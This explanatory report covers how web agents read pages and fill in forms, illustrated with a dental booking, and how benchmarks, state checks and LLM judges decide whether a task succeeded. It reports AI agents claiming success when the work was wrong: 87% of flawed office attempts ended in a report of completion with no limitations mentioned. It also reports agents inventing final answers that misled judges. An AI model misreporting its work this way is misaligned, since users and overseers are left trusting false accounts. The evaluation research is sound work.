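# How well language models browse the web and fill in forms, and how to tell real competence from apparent success

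## What does a language model do when it fills in a web form?

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser so that it can read pages and act on them over many steps. The model itself only takes in text or images and outputs text. A separate program, the harness, shows the model the page, carries out the actions the model writes and determines when a run ends. People use web agents for errands such as ordering groceries or booking a dentist, and many of these errands end with a form. Appearances mislead most easily with forms, because the text on the screen can differ from what the browser has stored, and both can differ from what the website has recorded.

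### The loop

Most web agents run in a loop, which *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. The model receives an observation, which is a rendering of the current page, and writes an action, such as a click on a particular button. The harness performs the action in the browser and returns a new observation. The loop continues until the model issues an action that ends the run or the run reaches a step limit, which is 15 in that paper.

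In their notation, the model chooses an action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the instruction $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the history of earlier observations and actions. The action moves the website from state $s_t$ to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the harness returns $o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from the observation function $\Omega$, because the model receives only its output, never the state itself. For a booking site, the state includes a server-side appointment book that no page displays in full.

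The model also remembers only what the harness includes in its input from earlier steps. Enomoto and colleagues tested how much earlier pages help, using 330 tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built on the ServiceNow workplace platform. The tasks included ordering items and filling in records. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of them when given only the current page. Adding the pages from the previous nine steps raised this to 58.8%, but the input grew from about 6,700 tokens (word fragments) to about 39,000. Adding only the changes from one page to the next also gave 58.8%, with under 14,000 tokens. The other models they tested also did better with the full pages from nine steps, mostly by about two to six percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, 10.9 points, when it had only a small budget for reasoning.

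### Three ways for a page to reach the model

A clinic's booking page might have five controls: a text field for the name, a date picker, a dropdown for the appointment type, a consent checkbox and a submit button. A harness can pass this page to the model as source code, an accessibility tree or a screenshot.

HTML is the source code from which the browser builds the page. It has the most detail, but it is very long, with WorkArena pages running from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. It can also be out of date once someone starts filling in a form. MDN's *&lt;input type="checkbox"&gt;*, part of the Mozilla reference for web developers, explains that the "checked" attribute in the source records whether a box starts out ticked and does not change when somebody ticks it. A harness that passes on the source unchanged would therefore show the model an unticked consent box even after the model had ticked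 it.

An accessibility tree is a text outline of a page's buttons, fields and labels. Browsers and operating systems generate it for screen readers and other assistive technology, as *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, describes. For the clinic's page it might look like this:

```
[12] textbox 'Full name', required
[13] textbox 'Date', required
[14] combobox 'Appointment type', required
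[15] checkbox 'I accept the cancellation terms', required, not checked
[16] button 'Book appointment'
```

Five lines replace several screens of code, and the model can refer to each control by its number. But the outline drops most of the layout, so it may not show that a cookie banner is covering the button. It is also limited by the page's labelling. *Region4Web* (2026), which builds a method on accessibility trees, notes that they give weaker cues on pages drawn on a canvas (an area where a script draws the content as an image) and on pages whose markup does not identify buttons as buttons.

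A screenshot avoids that dependence on labelling. *OS-Omni* uses screenshots alone for its main results because they are available on every platform, even when an application doesn't expose clean data about its controls. But a screenshot leaves out anything off the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to identify web agents from their behaviour, gives the example of a button further down the page. An agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose the button, while an agent working from text may already have it in the outline. A screenshot also leaves out the options inside a closed dropdown. The model has to read values from the image too, and can mistake a 3 for an 8.

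The best format for giving a page to a model depends on the model. On WorkArena, Enomoto and colleagues found that switching from the accessibility tree to HTML raised GPT-5.1's score from 55.8% to 73.3% and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 52.4% to 67.0%. The same switch cut the score of the small open model gpt-oss-20b from 46.4% to 27.6%, partly because it began to refer to elements that did not exist. With HTML, the stronger models made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element. The researchers guess that these models used the styling information in the HTML to work out which elements were on top.

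Most of the stronger models' gain from HTML came from filtering and sorting lists and reading charts. On the 50 tasks of creating a record through a form, 13 of the 15 model configurations did worse with HTML than with the tree, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. The extra detail in HTML therefore seems to help little with form-filling, at least for models of that generation.

Those models date from early 2026 or before, and the ranking of representations has probably shifted since. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) gave newer models only screenshots of Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. Excel draws its grid on a canvas, so the page source would not have contained it. The best models scored 98%, and most of the points they lost came from misreading the screen.

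### The actions

The harness also determines what the model can do. Artificial Analysis gave its models a fairly typical set of 17 tools. They let a model take a screenshot, search the page, click, double-click, right-click, send keystrokes, scroll, wait, go to an address, go back, refresh and manage tabs. Another tool runs several actions in a single call, and "finish" ends the task. A model calls "finish" when it judges that the work is complete, and it can do so even if nothing has happened on the website.

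How the model specifies its target depends on how it receives the page. With the tree above, it can write `fill('12', 'Ana Ruiz')`. The harness then finds element 12 and enters the text through a browser-automation library such as Playwright. With a screenshot, the model has to supply click coordinates and then keystrokes.

These choices make it hard to compare agents across harnesses. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on single interface components, runs the same tasks under four arrangements:

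- a screenshot with an accessibility tree
- a screenshot with numbered marks drawn over the controls
- a bare screenshot
- a separate open-source framework called browser-use

The first three allow one action per step. A browser-use step can contain up to four, so a limit of 20 steps allows up to 80 actions. Bundling actions saves money, but the model doesn't check the page between them. If the calendar has opened over the dropdown, a click meant for the dropdown lands on a date.

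### One appointment, step by step

Suppose the user wants a check-up on Monday 14 December 2026, and the agent has the tree shown above.

The model begins with the name, and the harness types "Ana Ruiz" into the text field. The browser stores this as the control's *value*, which *Form control infrastructure*, a chapter of WHATWG's HTML standard, describes as internal state that "might not match the user's current input". In the standard's example, a person enters the word "three" into a field that expects digits, and the value does not change. For a plain name field, the input and the value normally match.

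The date is harder to fill in. A standard date field accepts a date entered in the expected format, but many sites build their own calendar. The agent clicks the field, receives a new observation showing the calendar, moves to the right month if necessary, and clicks on 14. The site's script then has to copy that day into the field that the form will send. If the agent closes the calendar too early, the day may look chosen while that field is still empty.

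A standard dropdown has no value of its own, so the browser uses whichever option is selected. If the agent opens the list and clicks away without choosing, the placeholder ("Choose a type") stays selected. The consent box then needs exactly one click, since a second would untick it. At this stage the screen shows a completed form, but the clinic has received none of it. If the agent stopped here, its last screenshot would look very much like a finished task.

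Clicking "Book appointment" makes the browser check the form before it sends anything. It tests each control in order against the rules in the page. A required field must not be empty, an email address must be in the right format, and a number or date must fall within any limits the page sets. If a control fails, the browser doesn't send the data and reports the problem, often by moving to that field and showing a short message beside it. An agent may miss that message, especially if its next observation is a text outline that leaves it out. If the failing control is hidden, the page may show no message at all, because the WHATWG HTML standard allows the browser to report a script error instead, which a user would find only in the developer tools. This can happen on sites that put a styled dropdown in front of a hidden standard one.

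The standard's limits on text length apply only if a user, rather than a script, made the last change to the field. A harness that writes text into a field by script can therefore get an over-long entry past the browser. W3C, the other main standards body for the web, warned in an older edition of the specification that automated tools may unintentionally bypass browser checks, and that servers should not rely on those checks.

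If every control passes, the browser sends the data. A form, in the account of MDN's *Sending form data*, is no more than a convenient way to set up a request to a server in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers share. The request for this appointment would carry one line of names and values:

```
name=Ana+Ruiz&date=2026-12-14&type=checkup&consent=on
```

If the agent had left an optional box unticked, such as one for a newsletter, the line would include neither the box's name nor its value, so the server would not receive an explicit "no".

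The clinic's server has to check everything again, because it has no way to verify what happened in the browser. It can also check things the browser could not, most importantly whether the 14th is still free. It writes the appointment into its database only if it accepts the request. It then replies, usually with a new page that confirms the booking or explains the refusal. But MDN's *Sending forms through JavaScript* points out that many web applications send their data by script and never load a new page. On such a site, the form may stay unchanged whether the booking succeeded or failed. An agent might then assume the booking failed and submit it again, creating a duplicate, or assume it succeeded and report an appointment that does not exist.

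### What counts as doing the task

Booking the appointment is a *state-changing task*, which means the agent must change something on the site, for example by placing an order, making a booking or submitting a form. In a *read-only task*, the agent only has to find information on the site's pages, such as which days the clinic has free. An agent can fail at either kind, but a wrong answer to a read-only task doesn't change the site.

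The outcome of a state-changing task depends largely on one message, the *terminal request*, which commits the task. In the example, it is the line of names and values above. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this request, with 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. A person first carried out each task and recorded the address, method and required fields of the request that would place the order or make the booking. When an agent later sent a matching request, a browser extension copied its contents and blocked it, so no order or booking went through. This method ruled out tasks with several irreversible steps, and because the request never reaches the server, a run cannot show how the server would have responded.

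The *trace* is the full record of a run: what the agent saw, wrote and did. Zhang and colleagues record it in five layers: a video of the session, a screenshot for each action, the network traffic, the agent's messages and the low-level browser actions. For the appointment, the screenshots could show a filled form and the agent could report success in its messages. The network traffic would show whether the request left the browser and which date it contained. A *state check* goes further by testing what the site contains after the run, without relying on the agent's account.

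A failure need not be serious if the user finds out about it. If the agent replies that the 14th is full, the user can pick another day. A *silent failure* produces no error, refusal or admission that a user would notice. For most purposes, the worst kind is a *false success*, in which the agent says that the task is done but a state check shows that it is not. A patient might then turn up on Monday and find that the clinic has no record of the booking.

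An agent that books an appointment correctly ten times out of ten may be reading the page each time, or it may be following a routine that suits most booking forms: enter the name and date, choose the first option in the list, tick the box and press the button at the bottom. *Scripted behaviour* here means a sequence of actions that follows a stored or expected routine and does not depend on what the page currently shows. It is not always a fault, since it is quick and people also fill in forms by habit. But it causes mistakes when the first option is "Emergency", or when ticking the box signs the patient up for marketing.

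*Genuine competence* here means that a state check confirms the agent's success, and that the agent still succeeds when irrelevant features of the page change and adapts when relevant ones change. If the clinic moves the consent box or renames the button "Confirm", a competent agent still makes the booking. If the 14th disappears from the calendar, it does something different, such as asking the user. A *perturbation test* repeats a task after either kind of change.

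This operational definition concerns what an agent does across a set of runs and makes no claim about consciousness or inner understanding. Its weakness is that the verdict depends on which changes the tester thought to try. A routine with enough branches to handle all of those changes would count as competent. That seems right for someone who wants a dental appointment, but it is less satisfactory for someone who has to predict how the agent will behave on an untested site.

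### From test pages to consumer products

Research on software that operates web pages predates today's language models. World of Bits (2017) was a platform for training agents that received a page's structure and pixels and responded with mouse and keyboard actions. The agents completed some tasks but scored low compared with people, according to the survey *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023). Mind2Web (2023) collected recordings of 2,350 tasks from 137 websites, so a model could predict the next action but could not carry out the task. WebArena (2024) set up working copies of websites on the researchers' own servers, with 812 tasks and scripts to check the results.

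By the end of 2026, web agents had become an ordinary consumer product. OpenAI introduced its Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user connects. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, so the Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

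Meta launched its rival, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists filling out forms among Muse's abilities. A separate "Sentinel" agent has to approve anything that Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. It also keeps an audit trail for the user to inspect. Asking for approval protects people from orders they did not want, but it does less to help when the user approves a booking and the clinic never receives it.

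Other agents work inside the user's own browser. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs* that in October OpenAI let ChatGPT take control of tabs in Google Chrome. Google is gradually releasing a similar feature, and its *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* suggests using it to reserve restaurant tables and schedule appointments. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an agent that fills in forms through the user's existing browser sessions, so it can act on sites where the user is already logged in.

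## How can anyone tell whether a web task was completed?

A user can check whether an agent booked a dental appointment by phoning the clinic. But researchers who run an agent on hundreds of tasks need a rule or a reviewer to label each run a success or a failure, and any mistakes in those labels affect the success rate they publish. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 23 of the verdicts wrong. In 16 of these cases, the agent had completed the task but the checker had marked it as a failure. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. For example, one was a question about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

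### Checks that a program can run

The simplest check compares the agent's actions with a recording of a person doing the same task. Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of recordings, is used this way. The check is easy to run and repeat because it needs no live website, but it penalises an agent that reaches the booking form through the search box when the person used the menu. Recordings also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examined 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated recording.

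Other checks use only the end result of a run, which may be the address of the final page, the text on it, or the agent's answer. *WebArena* (2023) scores many of its tasks this way, sometimes requiring an exact match and sometimes only that the answer include a certain string. String matching can pass wrong answers and fail right ones. If the right answer is "5", a checker that searches for that character passes "15" and fails "five". Dong and colleagues found a WebArena run in which the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. Matching the address can pass an agent that reaches the right page but does nothing there. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation gives an example in which a task asked for data, the agent only opened the page that contained it, and the original WebArena checker passed the run.

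A state check might open a saved file or, for the appointment, search the clinic's database for a record with Ana Ruiz's name, the right date and the right appointment type. WorkArena checks ServiceNow records this way. Dong and colleagues' sample included 24 runs that WorkArena had marked as failures, and they found no wrong verdicts among them. State checks usually err by rejecting valid results. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examined the check scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and found no wrongly passed runs but more than 30 wrongly failed ones. In one, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg". State checks also require access to the server, which outsiders rarely have, so researchers mostly use them on copies of websites.

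ClawBench captures the final request the browser sends, which avoids the need for server access. But this method leaves the server's response unknown, and it can mark an agent as failed even when the agent got the right result another way. For example, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can create a requested forum post through the site's programming interface, in which case the browser never sends the expected request.

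### Reviewers who read the trace

People can recognise success even when an agent takes an unexpected route or words its answer differently, so most studies judge other methods against human review. Human review is slow and fairly expensive. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* gives a price of $3,500 for reviewing 300 runs. Reviewers also make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators label runs, then showed them an automatic verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, after seeing something in the reasoning that they had missed.

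Human reviewers usually work from screenshots and a list of actions. If the task was to book a clinic appointment, a confirmation page is good evidence that the clinic has the booking, but the reviewer hasn't checked the clinic's appointment records. A human-graded score is therefore weaker evidence than a check of the server's state, at least for tasks that change that state.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads a trace and decides whether the agent did the task. It costs much less than a person and works on any website, but it has the same limited evidence and can misread it. A long run may contain a hundred screenshots, and the judge may not receive the one that shows a wrong date. Confident closing messages from the agent can also mislead it.

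### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and really completes 30 of them. The table shows how three invented graders might label the runs.

| Grader | Rightly passed | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Rightly failed | Precision | Recall | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 27 | 18 | 3 | 52 | 60% | 90% | 79% |
| Strict | 15 | 3 | 15 | 67 | 83% | 50% | 82% |
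| Fails every run | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | undefined | 0% | 70% |

*Precision* is the share of passed runs that actually succeeded, which is 27 out of 45 for the lenient grader. *Recall* is the share of successful runs that the grader passed, which is 27 out of 30. *Raw agreement* is the share of all runs that the grader labelled correctly. Researchers rarely know for certain which runs succeeded, so they compare the grader's labels with human labels.

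Raw agreement can mislead when most runs fail. The grader that fails everything still reaches 70%, and the strict grader has higher agreement than the lenient one even though it misses half of the successes. Agreement can also mislead when most runs succeed. If an agent succeeds 97% of the time, a grader that passes every run has 97% agreement but detects no failures.

Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

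$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned its usual number of passes at random. Kappa is about 0.56 for the lenient grader, 0.52 for the strict one and 0 for the one that fails everything.

A success rate can also look accurate because errors cancel out. In *StructAgent* (2026), an LLM judge disagreed with human labels on 21 of 150 runs (14%). It wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed 14, so the success rate based on its verdicts was only 4.7 percentage points too low.

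### Rules miss successes and judges miss failures

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared both kinds of automatic grader with human experts. The experts labelled 1,302 traces, produced by four models on tasks from five environments: WebArena, VisualWebArena (its picture-based version), WorkArena, WorkArena++ (a harder version of WorkArena) and AssistantBench (questions about the open web). For each trace, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused unwanted side effects and whether it got stuck repeating itself.

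The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so the runs they passed were usually successes, but they missed about 44% of the successful runs. The LLM judges made the opposite error, counting too many failures as successes. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts.

These errors also distorted comparisons between models. Xue and colleagues report from the same data that, on the WebArena tasks, the experts found a success rate of 55.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.3% for the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The rules gave 30.8% and 29.5%, which removed nearly all of Claude's lead. An LLM judge built on GPT-4o gave 64.1% and 52.6%, which cut the lead by about half. Adding a fixed correction to every score would not have repaired either comparison, because the size of the error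 differed between the two models.

Expert labels also depend on the definition of success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had marked successful and, using their own guidelines, counted eight as failures.

The agents in AgentRewardBench are now old, but rules still miss successes with newer ones. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four configurations and had people review every failure. The review raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, and in the best configuration it rose from 30.9% to 38.2%. Some answers were right but in the wrong format, and in some runs the agent had changed the site correctly without satisfying the final rule. With a limit of 15 steps, the original checker counted 49 successes whether or not the agent was given written guidance.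 The corrected counts were 61 with guidance and 58 without.

Neither Gan and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues reviewed runs that the checkers had passed, so their audits can show that benchmarks undercount successes but not how many recorded successes were false.

### Corrected versions of WebArena

Developers noticed WebArena's faults early and began fixing them separately. *AgentOccam* (2024) lists faulty checkers, including one that opened the wrong page when checking a forum task. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks. Some had only spelling mistakes, but one gave 24 orders as the reference answer when the correct number was 21. Because each team made its own corrections, two scores reported "on WebArena" might no longer refer to the same test.

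*WebArena Verified* is an attempt to give researchers a shared, corrected version of the WebArena benchmark. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and replaced string matching with comparisons that recognise data types, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. The agent has to return its answer in a fixed format and state whether it retrieved something, changed something or only navigated. For tasks that change something on the site, the abstract describes a check of the site's stored state. The documentation describes a checker that uses the recorded traffic between browser and server, including the server's response codes. Researchers can therefore rescore an old run without running the websites.

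Traffic records are stronger evidence than a screenshot, but a server can return a normal response code with a page showing that the appointment is no longer available. The developers report that the corrections reduced the number of runs wrongly marked as failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent they tested. The abstract lists 137 tasks in the "Hard" subset, but the documentation lists 258, so a score on that subset means little unless the number of tasks is reported with it.

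Scores from different versions of WebArena can't be compared directly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 67.3% on WebArena-Verified. Gan and colleagues report 38.2% for the later GPT-5.5, but they used different tasks and a limit of 25 steps, so the lower score does not show that the newer model is worse.

### Why WebVoyager flattered agents

WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark that uses live websites and an LLM judge, produced the opposite error. OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use both reported success rates close to 90% on it. Xue and colleagues suspected that these rates were too high and found three reasons why.

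WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. Many of the tasks can also be solved without operating the websites. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The benchmark's judge was also unreliable. It receives the agent's final answer along with the screenshots, and it often passed runs in which the agent had invented that answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed with people 73.9% of the time on average.

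Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They drew most of the tasks from Mind2Web and a related set, wrote 75 new ones, and left out any that were ambiguous, impossible or behind a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots). They graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needed: 83 tasks took up to five steps, 143 took six to ten, and 74 took eleven or more. The simple search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample.

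Xue and colleagues then tested six agents, starting each task on the named website and telling the agents not to use Google. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, including Browser Use at 30.0% and SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, at 30.7%. Scores were lower than on WebVoyager because the tasks were harder and the grading was stricter, so the drop alone does not show how lenient the old judge was.

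These scores are now out of date, but they changed how developers report results. A demonstration on 15 familiar sites had looked like general ability to use the web, but it overstated Browser Use's ability by about 60 points.

### WebJudge

Human review of every run would have made the new benchmark slow to use, so Xue and colleagues also built an LLM judge called WebJudge. It works in three steps:

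1. The model reads the task and lists its key points. For the dental appointment, these would be the clinic, the date and the type of appointment.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It decides between success and failure from the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge does not receive the agent's final response, because agents sometimes invent results there. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the benchmark, tells users to leave all the agent's statements out of the judge's input.

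With OpenAI's o4-mini as its underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. It gave all six agents lower success rates than people did, by 3.8 points on average and by nine points for Claude Computer Use 3.7. With GPT-4o, it gave all six higher rates than people did. An agreement rate may therefore not hold when the judge, its underlying model or the set of agents changes.

### Where Online-Mind2Web stands now

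By late 2026 the best agents had nearly perfect scores on the benchmark. On the human-graded leaderboard that Careerflow publishes, Hark's Handoff is first with 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 is second with 97.3%, a difference of one task in 300. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) had first reported 94.5% from an internal evaluation. The Ohio State team and Careerflow then reviewed the runs and raised the figure. The change of grader moved Navigator's score by 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap between first and second place.

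Machine-graded and self-reported scores belong in a separate list. OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4, but Yutori notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its evaluation method. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page, which collects published results, lists 97.0% for a Browser Use product, graded by a judge that the product's developers built. Yutori reports 90.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from its own evaluation under the official guidelines. These agents are clearly far better than those of early 2025, but the differences among their scores may come from the graders.

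Older agents with both kinds of score show how large that effect can be. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reported human grades from the company Halluminate alongside WebJudge's, and Steel.dev lists the pairs:

| Agent | Human reviewers | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator (first version) | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

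Human reviewers placed Claude 4.5 last, while WebJudge placed it second.

Two other published figures may mislead. The top score on a Princeton leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, is only 42.33%, for GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness, because the maintainers have stopped adding new models. Careerflow's list gives an agent called ACT-2, supposedly running on GPT-5.4, exactly the same scores as the much older ACT-1 at every level of difficulty, which is probably a mistake.

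### Better judges in 2026

Rosset and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research, built a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it cannot fit them to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the judge goes by the screenshot.

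The verifier scores process and outcome separately. If an agent finds the right product and then reaches a login page it has no password for, it can get full marks for process, but it still fails on outcome because the user didn't get the product.

On 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, the Universal Verifier wrongly passed 1% of the runs that people had marked as failures, compared with 22% for WebJudge and 45% for WebVoyager's judge. On 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by the same agent, the figures were 8%, 40% and 60%. The Universal Verifier did better partly because it was stricter, and it also failed nearly a third of the runs that people had marked as successes. Giving WebVoyager's judge a stronger model, GPT-5.2, had a similar effect. On the 140 runs, the share of failures it wrongly passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it wrongly failed rose from 24% to 44%.

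Rosset and colleagues also used their verifier to rescore GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager, and the success rate fell from 90.6% under the original judge to 71.0%. The runs were the same, so the whole drop came from the grading. The true rate may lie between the two, because the stricter verifier rejects many real successes.

A judge can also be more accurate when it has more evidence. *WebRetriever* (2026) gives its judge the sequence of requests that the browser sent, which can show whether the agent applied a filter. This judge agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three older Online-Mind2Web agents, compared with about 87% for WebJudge. However, it also used a newer model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the requests.

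By autumn 2026, some LLM judges were about as reliable as programmed checks. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a judge and programmed verifiers agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 runs. A person labelled a sample that deliberately included many of their disagreements, and the judge matched those labels more closely (kappa 0.84) than the programs did (0.77), although the researchers later corrected some of the programs. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents that use both screens and typed commands, people checked 480 runs that the judge had accepted and found 475 complete successes and five partial ones.

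Even careful judges need to know how to handle traces that don't show whether the task was completed. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had judges assess the same runs under two instructions. The first was to decide whether the agent had probably succeeded, and the second was to decide whether the record supported success. With a judge model called Astra, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led Qwen2.5-VL by 8.33 points under the first instruction and 1.33 under the second.

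In one of these tasks, the agent had to choose the product in the second row and second column of a grid. Claude did so, while Qwen chose the second item in the first row. The saved record did not show which product was in which position, so Astra passed both runs when asked what was likely and neither when asked what the record supported. Once the researchers added that information, Astra passed only Claude's run under either instruction. When Astra could answer "unresolved" instead of having to choose success or failure, it did so for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's.

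### Changes nobody asked for

A state check for the dental appointment might pass the run if the expected record exists. The run would then pass even if the agent had booked the appointment twice, cancelled an existing one to free the slot or signed Ana up for marketing. Rosset and colleagues count such side effects as failures when they matter to the user, as when an agent buys a warranty along with the product. Their verifier searches the trace for side effects in a separate step, because nobody can list every unwanted action in advance.

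With access to the database, a tester can compare its contents before and after the run. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all changes and $E$ the set of changes that the task requires. The simple check asks only whether $E \subseteq \Delta$, meaning that every required change happened. A stricter check asks for

$$E \subseteq \Delta \subseteq E \cup T,$$

where $T$ contains harmless changes such as a new login time or a page-view count. Any other change fails the run. The difficult part is writing $T$. If it is too short, correct runs fail because of routine bookkeeping, and if it is too long, it may let through the marketing subscription.

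Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LOWAGENT*, built six websites, including a railway ticketing system and an airline booking site, and checked whether the right database records existed and held the right values. Where a task implied that nothing else should change, they checked that too. Outsiders can rarely see a live site's database, but they can compare the appointments, saved payment methods, subscriptions and basket contents shown in the account before and after a run.

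## How well do current models do, and how consistently?

The best models of late 2026 can do nearly all of the browser-based office work that testers have given them. Two of these models complete fewer than two thirds of the tasks on a broader benchmark from November, and top scores on four other tests from this year range from 44.5% to 86.4%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the age of the models, the choice of tasks and the scoring rule. An average score also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, which matters for repeated jobs such as a weekly grocery order.

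### Office files in a browser

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tried to build a difficult test of office work, but found in December 2026 that the top models already scored close to the maximum. In each of 52 tasks, the model gets a short brief and some files, which it edits in the web versions of Excel, Word or PowerPoint. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. If the brief is to enter the June total in cell C5, the program checks that C5 contains the right number and that the other cells have not changed.

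OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%, all at their highest reasoning setting. Most of the mistakes were in two tasks where the model had to follow a drawn line. Opus lost points only on those two of the 52 tasks, so its average of partial credit doesn't hide a small mistake in every file. If only perfect files counted, it would still have completed at least 50 tasks, or about 96%.

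The company audited the failures of seven models and found that misread values caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Five models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. So an agent could fill in the right cell every time but sometimes enter the wrong number because it had misread the value.

The agents rarely reported such errors. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. A single wrong item was enough for an attempt to lose points.

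The company also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models tools to run code and view images so they could edit files directly. The top models scored about two points higher this way, at much lower cost. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On 25 long banking tasks, with a median of ten source files per task, using code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

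Artificial Analysis reviewed several ways to make the tasks harder, such as removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever had made agents fail. None produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. This finding is strong evidence about editing files in Office, a well-known suite where the agent can usually see the result of each action. It is weaker evidence about websites in general, which can present obstacles that spreadsheets don't, such as a clinic refusing a booking.

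Results elsewhere on the web are more mixed. Steel.dev, which sells browser infrastructure, maintains *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, which lists a top score of 99.2% on WebVoyager. The top score is 51.9% on HealthAdminBench, where agents handle prior authorisations and insurance appeals in simulated hospital systems, and 33.3% on ClawBench, whose tasks end in orders and bookings. The leaders on those two tests are older models, so the low scores partly reflect which models have been tested.

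### The same models at 62%

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested Sol, Opus 5.5 and the open model Kimi 3.1 Pro on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted web applications, each imitating a familiar type of product, such as Slack, Notion or Airbnb. In one task, the agent has to find a support ticket about a failing VPN, then write a page in a separate notes application that summarises the ticket and names its owner. Sol and Opus each completed 62.3% of the tasks, and Kimi completed 60.7%. With 300 tasks, chance could move such a score by about five points either way, so the three models are effectively level.

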